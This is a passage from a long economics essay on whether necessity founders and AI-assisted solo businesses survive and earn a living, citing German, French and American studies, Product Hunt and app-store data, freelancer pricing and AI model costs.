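A business that closes has not always failed. According to Founder Reports, about 1.2 million businesses closed in 2024 and about 24,000 went bankrupt. Part of the gap exists because small owners who run out of money usually stop trading without filing for bankruptcy. But some owners close for good reasons. Furdas and Kohn (2011), in *Why Is Start-up Survival Lower Among Necessity Entrepreneurs?*, used a telephone survey by the German development bank KfW that asked founders why they had given up their businesses. Among the opportunity founders who gave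 up, 18% had sold the business or passed it to a successor, compared with 11% of the necessity founders. Another 9% of the necessity founders had always meant the business to be temporary. About three-quarters of all those who gave up had wound the business up, but that answer doesn't distinguish owners who ran out of customers from those who found a good job.

### Businesses without employees

Leaving out nonemployer businesses matters most for AI-enabled businesses, since many of the new founders don't plan to hire. The SBA Office of Advocacy counted 29.8 million nonemployers in 2022, or 82% of all small businesses, up from 15.4 million in 1997. That count could double because owners stay in business for decades or because more people try for a year and give up, so it is of little use for judging how long each business lasts.

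The nearest substitutes are surveys and bank records that include people who work alone. In the German survey, about two-thirds of founders started with neither partners nor employees. After three years, 73% of the opportunity founders and 58% of the necessity founders were still in business. Founder Reports gives a three-year survival rate of 61% for American employers that opened in 2015, so working alone doesn't seem to make a business much more likely to close. The comparison is rough because the countries and years differ, and because about half of the German founders worked on their business part-time. Someone with another income can keep a business open even if it doesn't earn enough to live on.

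Furdas and Kohn also found that necessity founders who began with employees were less likely to give up than those who began alone. They found no clear difference among opportunity founders. Necessity founders who can afford staff at the start may have better businesses, so this is weak evidence that hiring helps.

### How necessity founders do

JPMorganChase's *When opportunity knocks* (2024) follows over 880,000 small American firms that opened Chase business accounts between 2009 and 2022. The bank's researchers could also see the owners' personal accounts. They classed owners as necessity founders if they had received unemployment benefits in the year before opening the business account. Firms didn't need a payroll to be included, so the sample can include owners who work alone.

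By this rule, necessity founders started 4% to 6% of new firms from 2009 to 2014, 2% to 3% from 2015 to 2019, and 21% in 2021. The rule doesn't count many necessity founders, because some unemployed people don't qualify for benefits and others receive them by prepaid card or at another bank. The Kauffman Foundation, using a government household survey, found that about 13% of new founders in 2019 were necessity founders, several times JPMorganChase's share. Pandemic policy also explains part of the jump to 21%, because a larger share of unemployed people received benefits in 2020 than after the Great Recession.

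In the bank records, firms started by necessity founders had 21% lower sales in their first year than firms started by opportunity founders in the same state, industry and year, with owners of similar age, sex, race and savings. The typical necessity firm never caught up with the typical opportunity firm from the same year.

The difference in survival was much smaller. Just under 15% of opportunity firms that started in 2017 closed in their second year. Firms founded out of necessity were about one percentage point more likely to close that year, after allowing for the kind of firm and the state of the job market. The gap was widest among Black owners and narrowed in the third year.

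The one-point gap is probably too low, because JPMorganChase included only firms that had survived their first year. In the German survey, opportunity founders were about 9 points more likely than necessity founders to still be in business after two years, and 7 of those 9 points appeared in the first year. A sample that started with one-year-old firms would have shown second-year closure rates of 15% for necessity founders and 12% for opportunity founders, a gap of only 3 points. JPMorganChase also left out accounts with hardly any activity, so its data might not include a founder who built two products that nobody bought.

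When the pandemic shut restaurants and salons in 2020, the share of necessity founders who opened restaurants, hair salons and similar businesses rose sharply, probably because many of them had just lost jobs in those trades. Opportunity founders turned away from restaurants that year. Workers who lose jobs to AI could also start businesses in the trades where they lost them, and those trades may not recover as restaurants and salons did.

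### Whether necessity is the cause

Necessity founders might do worse because of who they are and what they start, rather than because they had no choice. Block and Sandner tested this in *Necessity and Opportunity Entrepreneurs and their Duration in Self-employment* (2007), using data on 606 Germans who became self-employed between 1990 and 2003. They classified people who had left their last job by choice as opportunity founders, and people who had lost it through dismissal or a closure as necessity founders. The opportunity founders stayed self-employed for 4.3 years on average and the necessity founders for 3.4 years. Nearly half of the founders were still in business when the data ended, so the true averages are longer.

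Opportunity founders were also more likely to have trained in the trade they entered (44% against 35%), and founders with such training stayed in business longer. When Block and Sandner allowed for education and training, the difference in how long the two groups stayed in business was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that necessity itself doesn't shorten a founder's time in business, and that it makes sense to support necessity founders, especially in trades they know.

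This conclusion is stronger than their numbers support. Before the adjustment, an opportunity founder's odds of giving up in a given year were about 24% lower than a necessity founder's. After it, they were 20% lower. The gap hardly changed, but it was only marginally significant before the adjustment, so a small change was enough to make it statistically insignificant.

The choice of industry made a bigger difference. When Block and Sandner also compared founders within the same industry, the odds were only 7% lower. With 606 founders, that estimate is compatible with anything from odds a third lower to odds almost a third higher, so it can't show that the groups are alike. And if losing a job pushes people into crowded trades that are easy to enter, industry is one way necessity harms their businesses, and controlling for it hides part of that harm.

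Furdas and Kohn came to the opposite conclusion with a much larger sample of 4,462 founders. Necessity founders were still clearly more likely to give up after allowing for age, education, previous employment, start-up capital, staff and industry. To see how much of the gap came from differences in characteristics, Furdas and Kohn estimated how long necessity founders would last if they had the same characteristics as opportunity founders, such as more capital, but gained no more from them than they do now. These differences explained only 6% of the gap after two years. The reverse calculation, which started from opportunity founders' results, gave about 15%.

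The rest of the gap comes from something the survey didn't measure, such as ability, effort or a wish to return to a job. The exact split is somewhat uncertain because the model predicts that only 57% of necessity founders survive two years, whereas about 71% of those in the survey did.

The two studies also define necessity differently. In the survey that Furdas and Kohn used, founders said whether they had mainly wanted to carry out their own business idea or had lacked other work. Some of them answered after their business had closed, so hindsight may make necessity look more harmful than it is. Block and Sandner avoided this problem by defining necessity by how the founder's last job ended.

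The evidence suggests that necessity founders do somewhat worse even when they resemble opportunity founders in other ways. Both larger samples show a gap after adjustment, and Block and Sandner's estimate is too imprecise to contradict them. Block and Sandner's finding about training is less reassuring for workers displaced by AI, because AI may have reduced demand for the trade they know.

### People can have both motives

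Some people who start a business after losing a job also want to run one. Caliendo and Kritikos (2019), in *I Want to, But I Also Need to*, studied more than 2,600 businesses started by unemployed Germans. Many researchers would class all of these founders as necessity founders, but some said they were drawn to the idea of running a business, and others cited both that and necessity. The paper's 2009 version, which covered nearly 1,900 of these businesses, found that founders with both motives stayed in business longer than those acting only out of necessity, even when they had been unemployed for the same length of time.

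Which positive motive a founder has also seems to matter. In *The Influence of Start-up Motivation on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Caliendo, Kritikos and Stier (2022) followed 2,034 German founders, some of them previously unemployed, for up to 40 months. Founders who wanted independence or financial success were more likely to stay in business, earn more and hire. Those who wanted to carry out an idea were more likely to innovate and expand. If an office worker who has always wanted independence loses a job to AI, the layoff may only bring forward a business that the worker had reason to run anyway.

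These are correlations. Good prospects give a founder more reason to be ambitious, so they may explain both the ambition and the result. But the studies do show that unemployment alone doesn't reliably predict how a founder will do.

### What public support changes

Germany has run large programs that pay unemployed people to start businesses. One, the "Ich-AG" (roughly "Me, Inc."), paid €600 a month in the first year, €360 in the second and €240 in the third, or €14,400 in total. Block and Sandner report that in 2004 the federal employment agency supported about 320,000 start-ups, more than half of the German total. They had no data on how much each founder received, so their study can't show whether the money helped.

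*Start-up subsidies for the unemployed* (Caliendo and Künn, 2011) compared participants in the German schemes with similar unemployed people who did not take part. About five years after starting, more than 80% of participants were in work, either in their own business or in a job, and they had higher employment and income than the comparison group. This is encouraging for displaced workers, but it measures employment rather than business survival. A founder who closed a failing shop and became an employee counts as a success, which seems right in terms of livelihood.

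In 2002, France reduced the risk of starting a business instead of paying people to start one. Until then, unemployed people who started a business could lose their right to benefits. The reform let them draw benefits while the business earned little, and return to them if it closed. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) found that more people started businesses after the reform. The new firms were smaller at first, but they survived and grew about as well as firms started before it.

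The French result is evidence against the assumption that easier entry must bring in worse founders. It fits better with the idea that capable people stay in jobs because they can't afford for a business to fail. A wider safety net might therefore help displaced workers more than a cheaper coding tool.

The reform created fewer jobs overall than the new firms did, because those firms took business from existing companies, which then employed fewer people. AI could have the same effect, and it also reduces the number of people each new firm needs.

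### More founders and more survivors

The survival rate of new businesses can fall sharply while the number that last barely changes. Suppose 100 people start businesses and 50 of those businesses survive for five years. If cheaper entry raises the number of founders to 140 and the survival rate falls to 35%, 49 businesses survive, one fewer than before, and 91 close instead of 50.

The newcomers' own failures could not alone explain a fall to 35%. Even if all 40 failed, the original 50 survivors would remain, and the survival rate would be 50 ÷ 140, or about 36%. The lower rate would mean that the newcomers had also caused some of the original founders to fail, for example by undercutting their prices.

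Suppose that 50 of the original 100 founders' businesses still last, but only 10 of the 40 newcomers' businesses do. The total rises to 60 lasting businesses, while the survival rate falls to 43%. Ten more people own a lasting business, and 30 more have lost time and savings. If the newcomers do as well as everyone else, as in France, 70 businesses last and the rate stays at 50%.

| Founders | Five-year survival rate | Still open | Closed |
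|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 140, newcomers as good as the rest | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 140, a quarter of newcomers survive | 43% | 60 | 80 |
| 140, newcomers also harm the others | 35% | 49 | 91 |

So far, the American figures for employers look more like a mild version of the 43% row than the 35% row. The fall in the one-year survival rate from 79.6% to 77.9% would cancel out only about a 2% increase in openings. The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that new businesses made up 14.2% of all business locations in 2023, up from 12.5% in 2019, a much larger rise. So more new employers are probably surviving their first year than before. There is no comparable rate for solo founders, so we can't tell whether the same is true of them.

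### A business can last and still pay badly

Survival rates don't measure how much owners earn. In Block and Sandner's sample, necessity founders earned €1,786 a month in their first year and opportunity founders €2,320, although both groups worked about 45 hours a week. Caliendo and colleagues cite a study by van Stel and others which also found that founders whose last job ended involuntarily tended to earn less than those who had left by choice. These incomes are self-reported, and self-employed people may understate them, but it is hard to see why necessity founders would do so more than other founders.

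Even people who choose self-employment often earn less than they would as employees. Hamilton (2000), in *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?*, found that the typical American man who had been in business for ten years earned about 35% less than he could have in a job. His data are from the 1980s. Many of these owners may have accepted lower pay in exchange for independence, but necessity founders are less likely to have made that choice. In the German data, necessity founders rated their work satisfaction at 6.8 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for opportunity founders.

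The American bank data cover sales, not income, but they suggest that margins may be thin. Typical necessity firms that started in 2018, 2020 and 2021 had sales of between $80,000 and $90,000 in their second year. That money must cover supplies, rent, software and any staff. If a third remained, the owner would earn less than $30,000 before tax.

The typical necessity firm that started in 2021 had about $4,000 in the bank a year later, compared with $6,000 for the typical opportunity firm. At the sales figures above, $4,000 is about two and a half weeks' revenue. An owner with that little in reserve can't easily turn down a client who pays late, so the owner may fail the livelihood test even if the business counts as a survivor.

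In some conditions, low pay and long survival go together. JPMorganChase found that when the share of jobs that were unfilled rose by one percentage point, a firm's chance of closing in its second year rose by about the same amount, probably because some owners give up their business when they can get a job. If AI made jobs scarcer, more of these owners would keep their businesses open.

Suppose competition cuts a founder's business earnings from 70 to 50. If a job paying 60 is available, the founder closes the business and takes the job. If AI has pushed that wage down to 40, the founder keeps the business going but earns 10 less than in the first case.

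## Whether AI improves a founder's chances

Almost all of this survival evidence comes from businesses that opened before cheap AI. AI can improve founders' chances by making them better at their work, but it can also hurt their chances by bringing in rivals with the same tools. An experiment that gives AI to a few hundred owners mostly measures how much the tools help, because it barely changes the competition those owners face. Market-wide data reflect the extra competition, but they also reflect changes in who starts a business.

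### What happens after launch

Much of the market evidence comes from Product Hunt, a website where founders present new digital products and users vote on them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, compared solo founders with teams across more than 160,000 launches. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, which they wrote with Jaeyong Song, gives the detailed figures. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023, from 29,326 to 41,169. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches. Solo founders gained the most in fields where teams had been common, such as subscription software and financial technology.

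The share of solo founders' products with no update on Product Hunt within a year of launch rose from 95.1% before ChatGPT to 97% afterwards. Kim and Kang see this as a shift towards short-lived projects with little commitment. The measure is crude, though, because a founder with 1,000 paying customers may have no reason to announce a new version on Product Hunt. Solo launches also increased so much that the number of products with an update may still have risen.

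Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, used a better measure of survival, whether a product's website still had visitors a year after launch. (Vibecoding means having AI write software without fully checking the code.) They studied 45,226 ventures that first launched on Product Hunt between 2021 and 2024. They had an AI model judge how much of each type of product AI could build, then compared launches before and after October 2022, when AI coding tools began to spread. The table gives the increases relative to products that AI can hardly build.

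| Type of product | Increase in launches | Increase in launches with visitors a year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI can build nearly all of it | 15% | 5%, which could be chance |
| AI can build part of it | 19% | 11% |

For both types, launches grew faster than survivors. Suppose 50 of every 100 partly automatable products used to have visitors after a year. Now there would be 119 launches, and about 55 would still have visitors after a year, a survival rate of 47%. More founders would have a live product, but each new product would be slightly less likely to survive.

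Cao and Bhatia conclude that AI produces lasting ventures only where it builds part of the product. They reason that if AI can build the whole product, customers can make their own version and rivals can copy it. That is plausible, but the 5% estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true increase could be 11% or more, and the two types of product may not differ at all.

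Their result on founders' backgrounds is firmer. The whole increase in lasting ventures came from those with at least one founder who had a degree or a recent job in a field such as engineering, computing or mathematics. For ventures without such a founder, the effect was close to zero. Among partly automatable products, the difference between the two groups is too large to be chance. People without a technical background can launch software too, as Snyder did with a fundraising platform built using AI. But there is no sign in these data that AI increased the number of nontechnical founders whose products lasted.

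The launch data ends in December 2024, and AI coding tools have improved a lot since. Better tools might let people without technical training build products that last, but they might also increase the number of products that anyone can copy.

### Solo founders and teams

According to *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, teams' share of Product Hunt's daily top ten rose from 50% before ChatGPT to 53% afterwards, although their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. An increase in weak solo products can't explain the rise, because weak products don't reach the top ten.

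One possible reason is that good teams gained more from AI than good solo founders did. Another is that the ranking depends on votes and comments, and five people can ask more friends to vote than one can. Those votes may matter more now that the site is crowded. Teams of five or more gained the most places, which fits either explanation. The top ten always has ten places, so it can't show whether solo founders' products improved.

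Revenue is a better guide. In the Stripe data that Carey analysed, solo founders at first earned more than teams. By the 24th month, however, the top tenth of teams earned 53% more than the top tenth of solo founders, even after Carey adjusted for investors' money. At the 99th percentile of startups without outside investors, teams earned only 5% more.

One founder can do about as well as a team, but this evidence covers only roughly the top 1% of founders. They may have had skills or contacts that would have made them successful anyway, and they may also have had staff. Carey quotes one founder who attributes the success of the strongest solo founders partly to good hires and advisers.

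The earnings gap between the best solo founders and the typical one has grown. Four years ago, the top tenth earned about 34 times as much as the median in their first six months, and in 2025 they earned 61 times as much. At the best companies, nearly 30% of the first month's customers came back the next month, compared with 8% at typical companies. A founder who loses 92% of customers within a month has to keep finding new ones, which AI has not made easy.

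Carey also found that the median solo founder who sold to businesses had more than four times the revenue of the median one who sold to consumers. This may be good news for laid-off office workers, who often know what companies in their old industry need. But more able founders may choose to sell to businesses, which could explain part of the gap.

Carey's comparison of solo founders and teams probably leaves out many companies that closed early, because it covers only those that incorporated in 2022 and 2023 and had at least two years of revenue data. If solo founders gave up in the first year more often than teams did, the solo founders who remain would look better than solo founders as a whole.

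### Whether AI advice helps a business

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from the ability of the people who choose to use it. The best known is *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, which tested AI advice on 640 small-business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. A randomly chosen half could send questions over WhatsApp to an AI adviser running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The other half received a standard business-training guide.

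On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15%. The evidence that the effect differed between the two groups is stronger than the evidence that the second group gained.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that struggling owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and buying advertisements, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their own business. For example, a car wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and a cybercafe owner rented out gaming accessories.

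A price cut can hurt profits badly when margins are thin. Suppose a shop buys 100 items a month for 80 cents each and sells them for $1 each, making $20. If the owner cuts the price by 5%, the margin falls from 20 cents to 15, and the shop must sell about 133 items to make the same $20. An owner who knows how customers respond to prices can tell whether that is likely, but a struggling owner may not know this.

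This is a serious problem for the hope that AI will make up for a lack of business experience. The result is also old by AI standards. Four-fifths of the owners had never used a generative AI tool, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4. A newer model might prompt the owner for the shop's costs before recommending a price cut. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that human coaches might help owners use the advice well, and that the AI adviser cost only a few dollars per person. But owners with a stronger model would still have to choose which advice to follow, and the experiment tested advice for existing businesses, not tools that build products for new ones.

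A later experiment, reported in Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), used newer models and a very different group of firms, 515 fast-growing startups around the world. Every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A random group also received case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI. The others attended workshops on general business practice.

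The startups with the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but their demand for staff did not change. One startup automated its bids for contracts, including compliance checks and pricing, without hiring technical staff. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

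The typical gain must have been much smaller than this average suggests, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Suppose 100 startups without the case studies earn $10,000 each, or $1 million in total. If 90 of 100 startups with the case studies also earn $10,000 each and the other ten earn $100,000 each, their total is $1.9 million. Revenue is 1.9 times as high, but 90 of the startups have gained nothing. The real results were probably less extreme, since more startups won paying customers.

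Because both groups had the same tools, the experiment also shows the value of knowing where to use AI rather than the value of AI itself. A startup that automates its bids can undercut competitors this year, but that knowledge spreads, and once competitors have read the same case study, much of the gain may go to customers through lower prices.

Neither experiment ran long enough to measure business survival. Other trials are under way. Anderson and colleagues are measuring how an AI tool affects Ugandan entrepreneurs' business practices, sales and profits, in a trial planned to run from November 2025 to November 2026 (*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, 2026). Balmaceda and Ronconi registered a trial in Chile of a short course that teaches owners marketing and record-keeping through AI (*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, 2025). Innovations for Poverty Action is testing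 an adviser that answers owners' spoken questions in Kiswahili and expects results in 2027. The Ugandan trial is the most similar to the Kenyan one, so it may show whether newer tools still leave weak owners worse off.

### Which experience AI rewards

The Kenyan result suggests that AI helps people more when they already know what they are doing. Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, looked for the same pattern in the decision to start a business. Using the LinkedIn profiles of about 950,000 Americans, they compared people from industries where workers use AI heavily with people from other industries, before and after ChatGPT's release.

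Among people who had held a research or engineering job, the heavy-use group's quarterly chance of starting a first business rose by 0.026 percentage points, about half the usual rate of 0.054%. Yan and Zhou found no significant difference among people who had never held such a job. Engineers and researchers with less than five years' experience showed almost no response, while those with five to 14 years responded most.

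Yan and Zhou found a similar pattern after 2012, when a breakthrough in image recognition set off an earlier wave of AI. That wave raised the yearly rate of first-time founding by 58% among researchers and engineers in exposed industries and had no detectable effect on others. AI tools then required specialist knowledge, so the result is less surprising than the one for ChatGPT, which anyone can use.

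This evidence covers who starts a business, not who succeeds. Starting one is a rough sign of expected success, because people are more likely to do it when they think it will make money, but they can be wrong. The comparison would also miss any effect that reached everyone equally. For example, a former teacher can use a chatbot to open an online shop as easily as a former bank clerk can. After ChatGPT's release, the share of people who called themselves founders rose among non-researchers too, in industries with both heavy and light AI use.

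The result also depends on how Yan and Zhou measured AI exposure. When they measured what AI could do in an industry instead of how much its workers used it, the increase among researchers and engineers shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence therefore supports the claim that technical people responded more, but it doesn't show that AI did nothing for others.

Cai and colleagues found a larger share of first-time founders in China after ChatGPT's release. This need not contradict Yan and Zhou, because a first-time founder can also be an experienced worker, such as an engineer who has spent ten years at one company. Both results make sense if AI can replace experience of running a company more easily than knowledge of a field. A chatbot can explain how to register for sales tax, but it is less likely to be able to explain why hospitals in one region keep rejecting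 a certain kind of scheduling software.

This is bad news for junior staff, who bore most of the job cuts at AI-exposed startups and have had little time to build such knowledge. More encouragingly for them, Cao and Bhatia found that among technically trained founders, lasting launches rose for people from junior posts as well as for former executives. The increase looked smaller for former middle managers, but that difference could be due to chance.

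### Why investors can afford more failures than founders can

Cheaper trials have changed the odds for startups before. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) studied what happened when software companies could rent computing power instead of buying it, a change they date to 2006, when Amazon introduced its cloud service. Venture capital firms responded with "spray and pray", giving small amounts of money and little supervision to more startups and becoming more likely to abandon each one.

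Abandoning most startups can be a good strategy for an investor. Suppose a fund has $1 million and testing a startup used to cost $100,000. If a test now costs $20,000, the fund can back 50 startups instead of 10, including ideas that were previously too unlikely to succeed to be worth testing.

| | Expensive trials | Cheap trials |
|---|---|---|
| Startups the fund can back | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 10% | 4% |
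| Expected successes | 1 | 2 |
| Expected failures | 9 | 48 |
| Chance that none succeeds | 35% | 13% |

The failure rate rises from 90% to 96% and the number of failures more than fivefold, but the fund expects twice as many successes and is much less likely to have none. Investors seem to be reacting to AI in the same way, since venture firms focused on markets exposed to AI have been making smaller first investments in more startups.

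A founder can't spread savings across 50 startups as a fund can. Someone who puts $20,000 into one of them has a 4% chance of success, while the same $20,000 is only 2% of the fund's money. In *2026 New Business Formation*, Terrazas (2026) reports on a survey of 1,051 new business owners by the payroll company Gusto. Personal savings were the most common source of start-up finance, and only 13% of the businesses had money from venture capital firms or wealthy individuals. Most founders therefore bear the losses themselves, without a portfolio to offset them.

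Cheap trials can still help a founder who runs several in a row. Suppose the $20,000 covers five months of living costs. If testing an idea used to take five months and had a 10% chance of success, the founder got one attempt. If AI cuts the time to one month, the founder gets five attempts. Even if each attempt has only a 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%.

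But AI may shorten the time needed to build a product without shortening the time needed to find out whether people will pay for it. If a test still takes five months, the founder gets one attempt, with a 4% chance of success. The founder's chances therefore depend on how quickly they can tell that an idea is bad. A booking tool can fail within weeks if nobody signs up, whereas the owner of a consultancy may need half a year of meetings to find out. Ewens and colleagues found that investors moved towards ventures that could be tested quickly and cheaply, and that the share of innovation in complex technologies fell.

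How much a failed business hurts its founder also depends on what work the founder can go back to. An engineer who can get another job at the old salary loses five months and some savings. A displaced clerk who runs out of savings may have to take whatever job is available and end up worse off than before the business. The "little supervision" that comes with small investments could make this worse, because inexperienced founders most need an investor's advice.

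### What nobody has measured yet

No study has yet compared how many AI-assisted businesses and similar businesses without AI survive for several years. The closest evidence is a second part of Cao and Bhatia, which follows 2,506 ventures that launched before AI coding tools spread, some for more than four years. AI made no detectable difference to whether they still had website visitors. It did help some of them grow, with visits more than doubling at ventures whose early teams were mostly engineers and whose products AI could partly build.

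Cao and Bhatia's evidence is useful but indirect. The ventures started without these AI tools, and the study inferred each venture's exposure to AI from its type of product instead of observing whether it used AI. The sample includes only ventures with at least one employee listed on LinkedIn. A website can also keep getting visitors long after its owner has stopped earning anything from it.

Bank records could provide better evidence. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* tracked small firms' accounts from 2019 to 2025 and counted a firm as an AI user when it paid for an AI service. Researchers could use these records to follow each year's new firms until they closed, and compare survival and cash flow for AI users and non-users. They could also look at owners' personal accounts, as the bank has done before, to see whether a surviving business supported its owner.

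But such a comparison could easily mislead. A firm that first pays for AI in its tenth month has already survived ten months, so users would appear to last longer even if AI did nothing. The researchers would have to compare it with firms that were also still open after ten months. More capable owners may also adopt AI sooner, and a founder who uses a free chatbot leaves no payment record.

New businesses that started without AI are also becoming harder to find. Terrazas reports that 60% of new owners used it to launch in 2025, double the rate two years earlier. Only 3% said they probably would not have started without it, so most would have done so anyway. That makes founders from earlier years a more reasonable comparison, but they started in a different economy and faced fewer rivals using AI.

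A long experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give paid AI tools and training to a random half of several thousand new founders, then follow both groups for five years. They would need to keep tracking founders whose businesses closed, and to record founders' household income and whether they had left for a better job. The 515 startups in *Mapping AI into Production* are already randomly split into two groups, so following up with them would be cheaper. That follow-up could show whether knowing more about AI helps a startup last, but not whether AI itself does, because both groups had the same tools.

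## How the gains are divided between founders, rivals, AI suppliers and platforms

A business can last for years and still leave its owner with little of what it earns. Rivals can undercut its prices, the company that supplies its AI model can charge more or withdraw the model, and an app store can take a cut of each sale. An owner in that position may fail the livelihood or independence test.

### When rivals can build the same product

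In the earlier example, AI cut the fixed costs of a booking-software business to $15,000 a year, so its owner needed only 500 customers to break even. This assumed music teachers would keep paying $50 a year, which left a margin of $30 on each. But AI cuts the same costs for competitors. Suppose a dozen people launch similar software and the price falls to $23. Each customer still costs $20 to serve, so the margin is $3 and the owner needs 15,000 ÷ 3 = 5,000 customers to break even, as many as before AI, when fixed costs were ten times as high. Taking home $60,000 would require 25,000 customers. The gain has gone to the teachers, who each save $27 a year.

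Only 2,000 teachers want the software, so this price can't last. Even a single seller serving all of them would need a margin of $7.50 to cover the fixed costs, so the price should recover to at least $27.50 as sellers give up. That could take a long time, because some sellers have other income and others will live on savings while they wait for their rivals to quit.

Mobile apps are the clearest case of supply growing faster than demand. *'Vibecoded' apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that the number of new apps in Apple's store doubled to about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, while downloads grew by 2%. If new apps get the same share of all downloads as before, the average new app now gets about half as many downloads. Marco Pérez, a Chicago software engineer,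 spent seven weeks on a news app that made about $500 and about a week on a second app that made $3,000.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have launched since mid-2025, but people's total use of them in the first three months after launch has not increased, and more of them fail to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them, but either way the average founder has fewer users to earn money from. Developers who adopted the full range of AI coding tools made 180% more changes to their code but published only 30% more releases, because people still had to review and launch the software. If AI takes over those steps too, many more products could reach the market and make the crowding worse.

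TechSpot (2026) reports a rise in AI-made copies of established apps, but its evidence is mostly complaints on social media, which can't show how common the copying is.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on 14,419 self-published genre fiction books sold on Amazon. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of these books selling each quarter grew 19-fold, but their revenue grew only 9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This overstates the decline because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. Every book in it was new at first, but later quarters include older titles, which usually sell less.

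A fairer comparison counts only sales in the first 90 days after each book's release. By that measure, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the decline isn't only a result of weak AI-written books lowering the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre group that AI text reached last, where revenue per book with no detected AI text rose by 35%. Readers' tastes may also have shifted between genres, so AI is the likely cause but not a proven one.

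Crowding doesn't always harm small producers as a group. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, report that annual releases on Steam, an online store for computer games, more than doubled from 9,654 in 2020 to over 20,000 in 2025. About 300 titles, equal to roughly 1.5% of the 2025 releases, grossed more than $1 million. Yet independent games earned 48% of Steam's revenue from full games by 2024, double their share in 2018. Small studios together took substantial business from large ones, even though most individual games earned little. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that makes AI tools for game developers, and the poor odds of success are an awkward finding for such a company. The growth in releases began before generative AI, and Madanamootoo and Alla don't attribute it to AI.

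### What freelancers can charge

Freelancing is the simplest business a displaced office worker can start, and its prices are relatively easy to observe. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of the freelance marketplace Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing services exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, which implies that each job paid about 3% less. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites another study in which job posts fell by 21% for automatable writing and coding and by 17% for image creation, compared with more manual work. Both studies measured the effects of early AI tools, so current effects may be larger.

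Clients can use AI too, which affects what they are willing to pay. Suppose a freelancer charges $300 for a report that takes ten hours, and AI cuts the time to four. As long as the client doesn't know, the freelancer earns $75 an hour instead of $30. If the client has tried the same tool and pays $30 an hour for four hours, the report brings in $120, and the freelancer needs two and a half times as many clients to earn the same income. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, concludes that the faster time becomes the basis for the price when both sides use AI. Most of the freelancers used AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market. The interviews can show how this happens, but they can't establish how much prices have fallen.

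Some freelancers are gaining from AI. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares AI-related job posts on Upwork with other posts. Clients set substantially higher budgets for fixed-price AI projects, and the hourly AI contracts they signed involved many more hours. Hourly rates were about the same for similar kinds of work, so freelancers with AI skills can earn more by working more hours but don't seem to get a premium for each hour. The study compares different jobs rather than following the same freelancers over time, so it doesn't show that a copywriter who learns to use AI will get these contracts.

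### What AI suppliers charge and sell

A founder whose product runs on another company's AI model pays for every use. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) gives the June price as $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $50 per million of output. Suppose the booking software includes an assistant that answers teachers' questions, using 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per answer. Each answer costs the seller 4.5 cents (2 cents for input and 2.5 for output), so a teacher who asks 220 questions a year costs about $10 a year.

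At a price of $50 per teacher, the seller pays the AI supplier $10, a fifth of its revenue, and has $20 of other costs, which leaves a margin of $20. If rivals push the price down to $33, the margin falls to $3, but the supplier still receives $10, more than three times what the seller keeps. The supplier may also be selling to all the rivals, in which case it loses nothing from the price war.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a given level of AI ability has dropped about a thousandfold. Firms don't necessarily spend less as a result. The paper's 2025 version gives a preliminary estimate that the price elasticity of demand is just above one, which means that when the price falls by 10%, firms use slightly more than 10% more AI and spend about as much as before. The extra AI may improve their products, but if their rivals buy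 it too, customers get most of the benefit.

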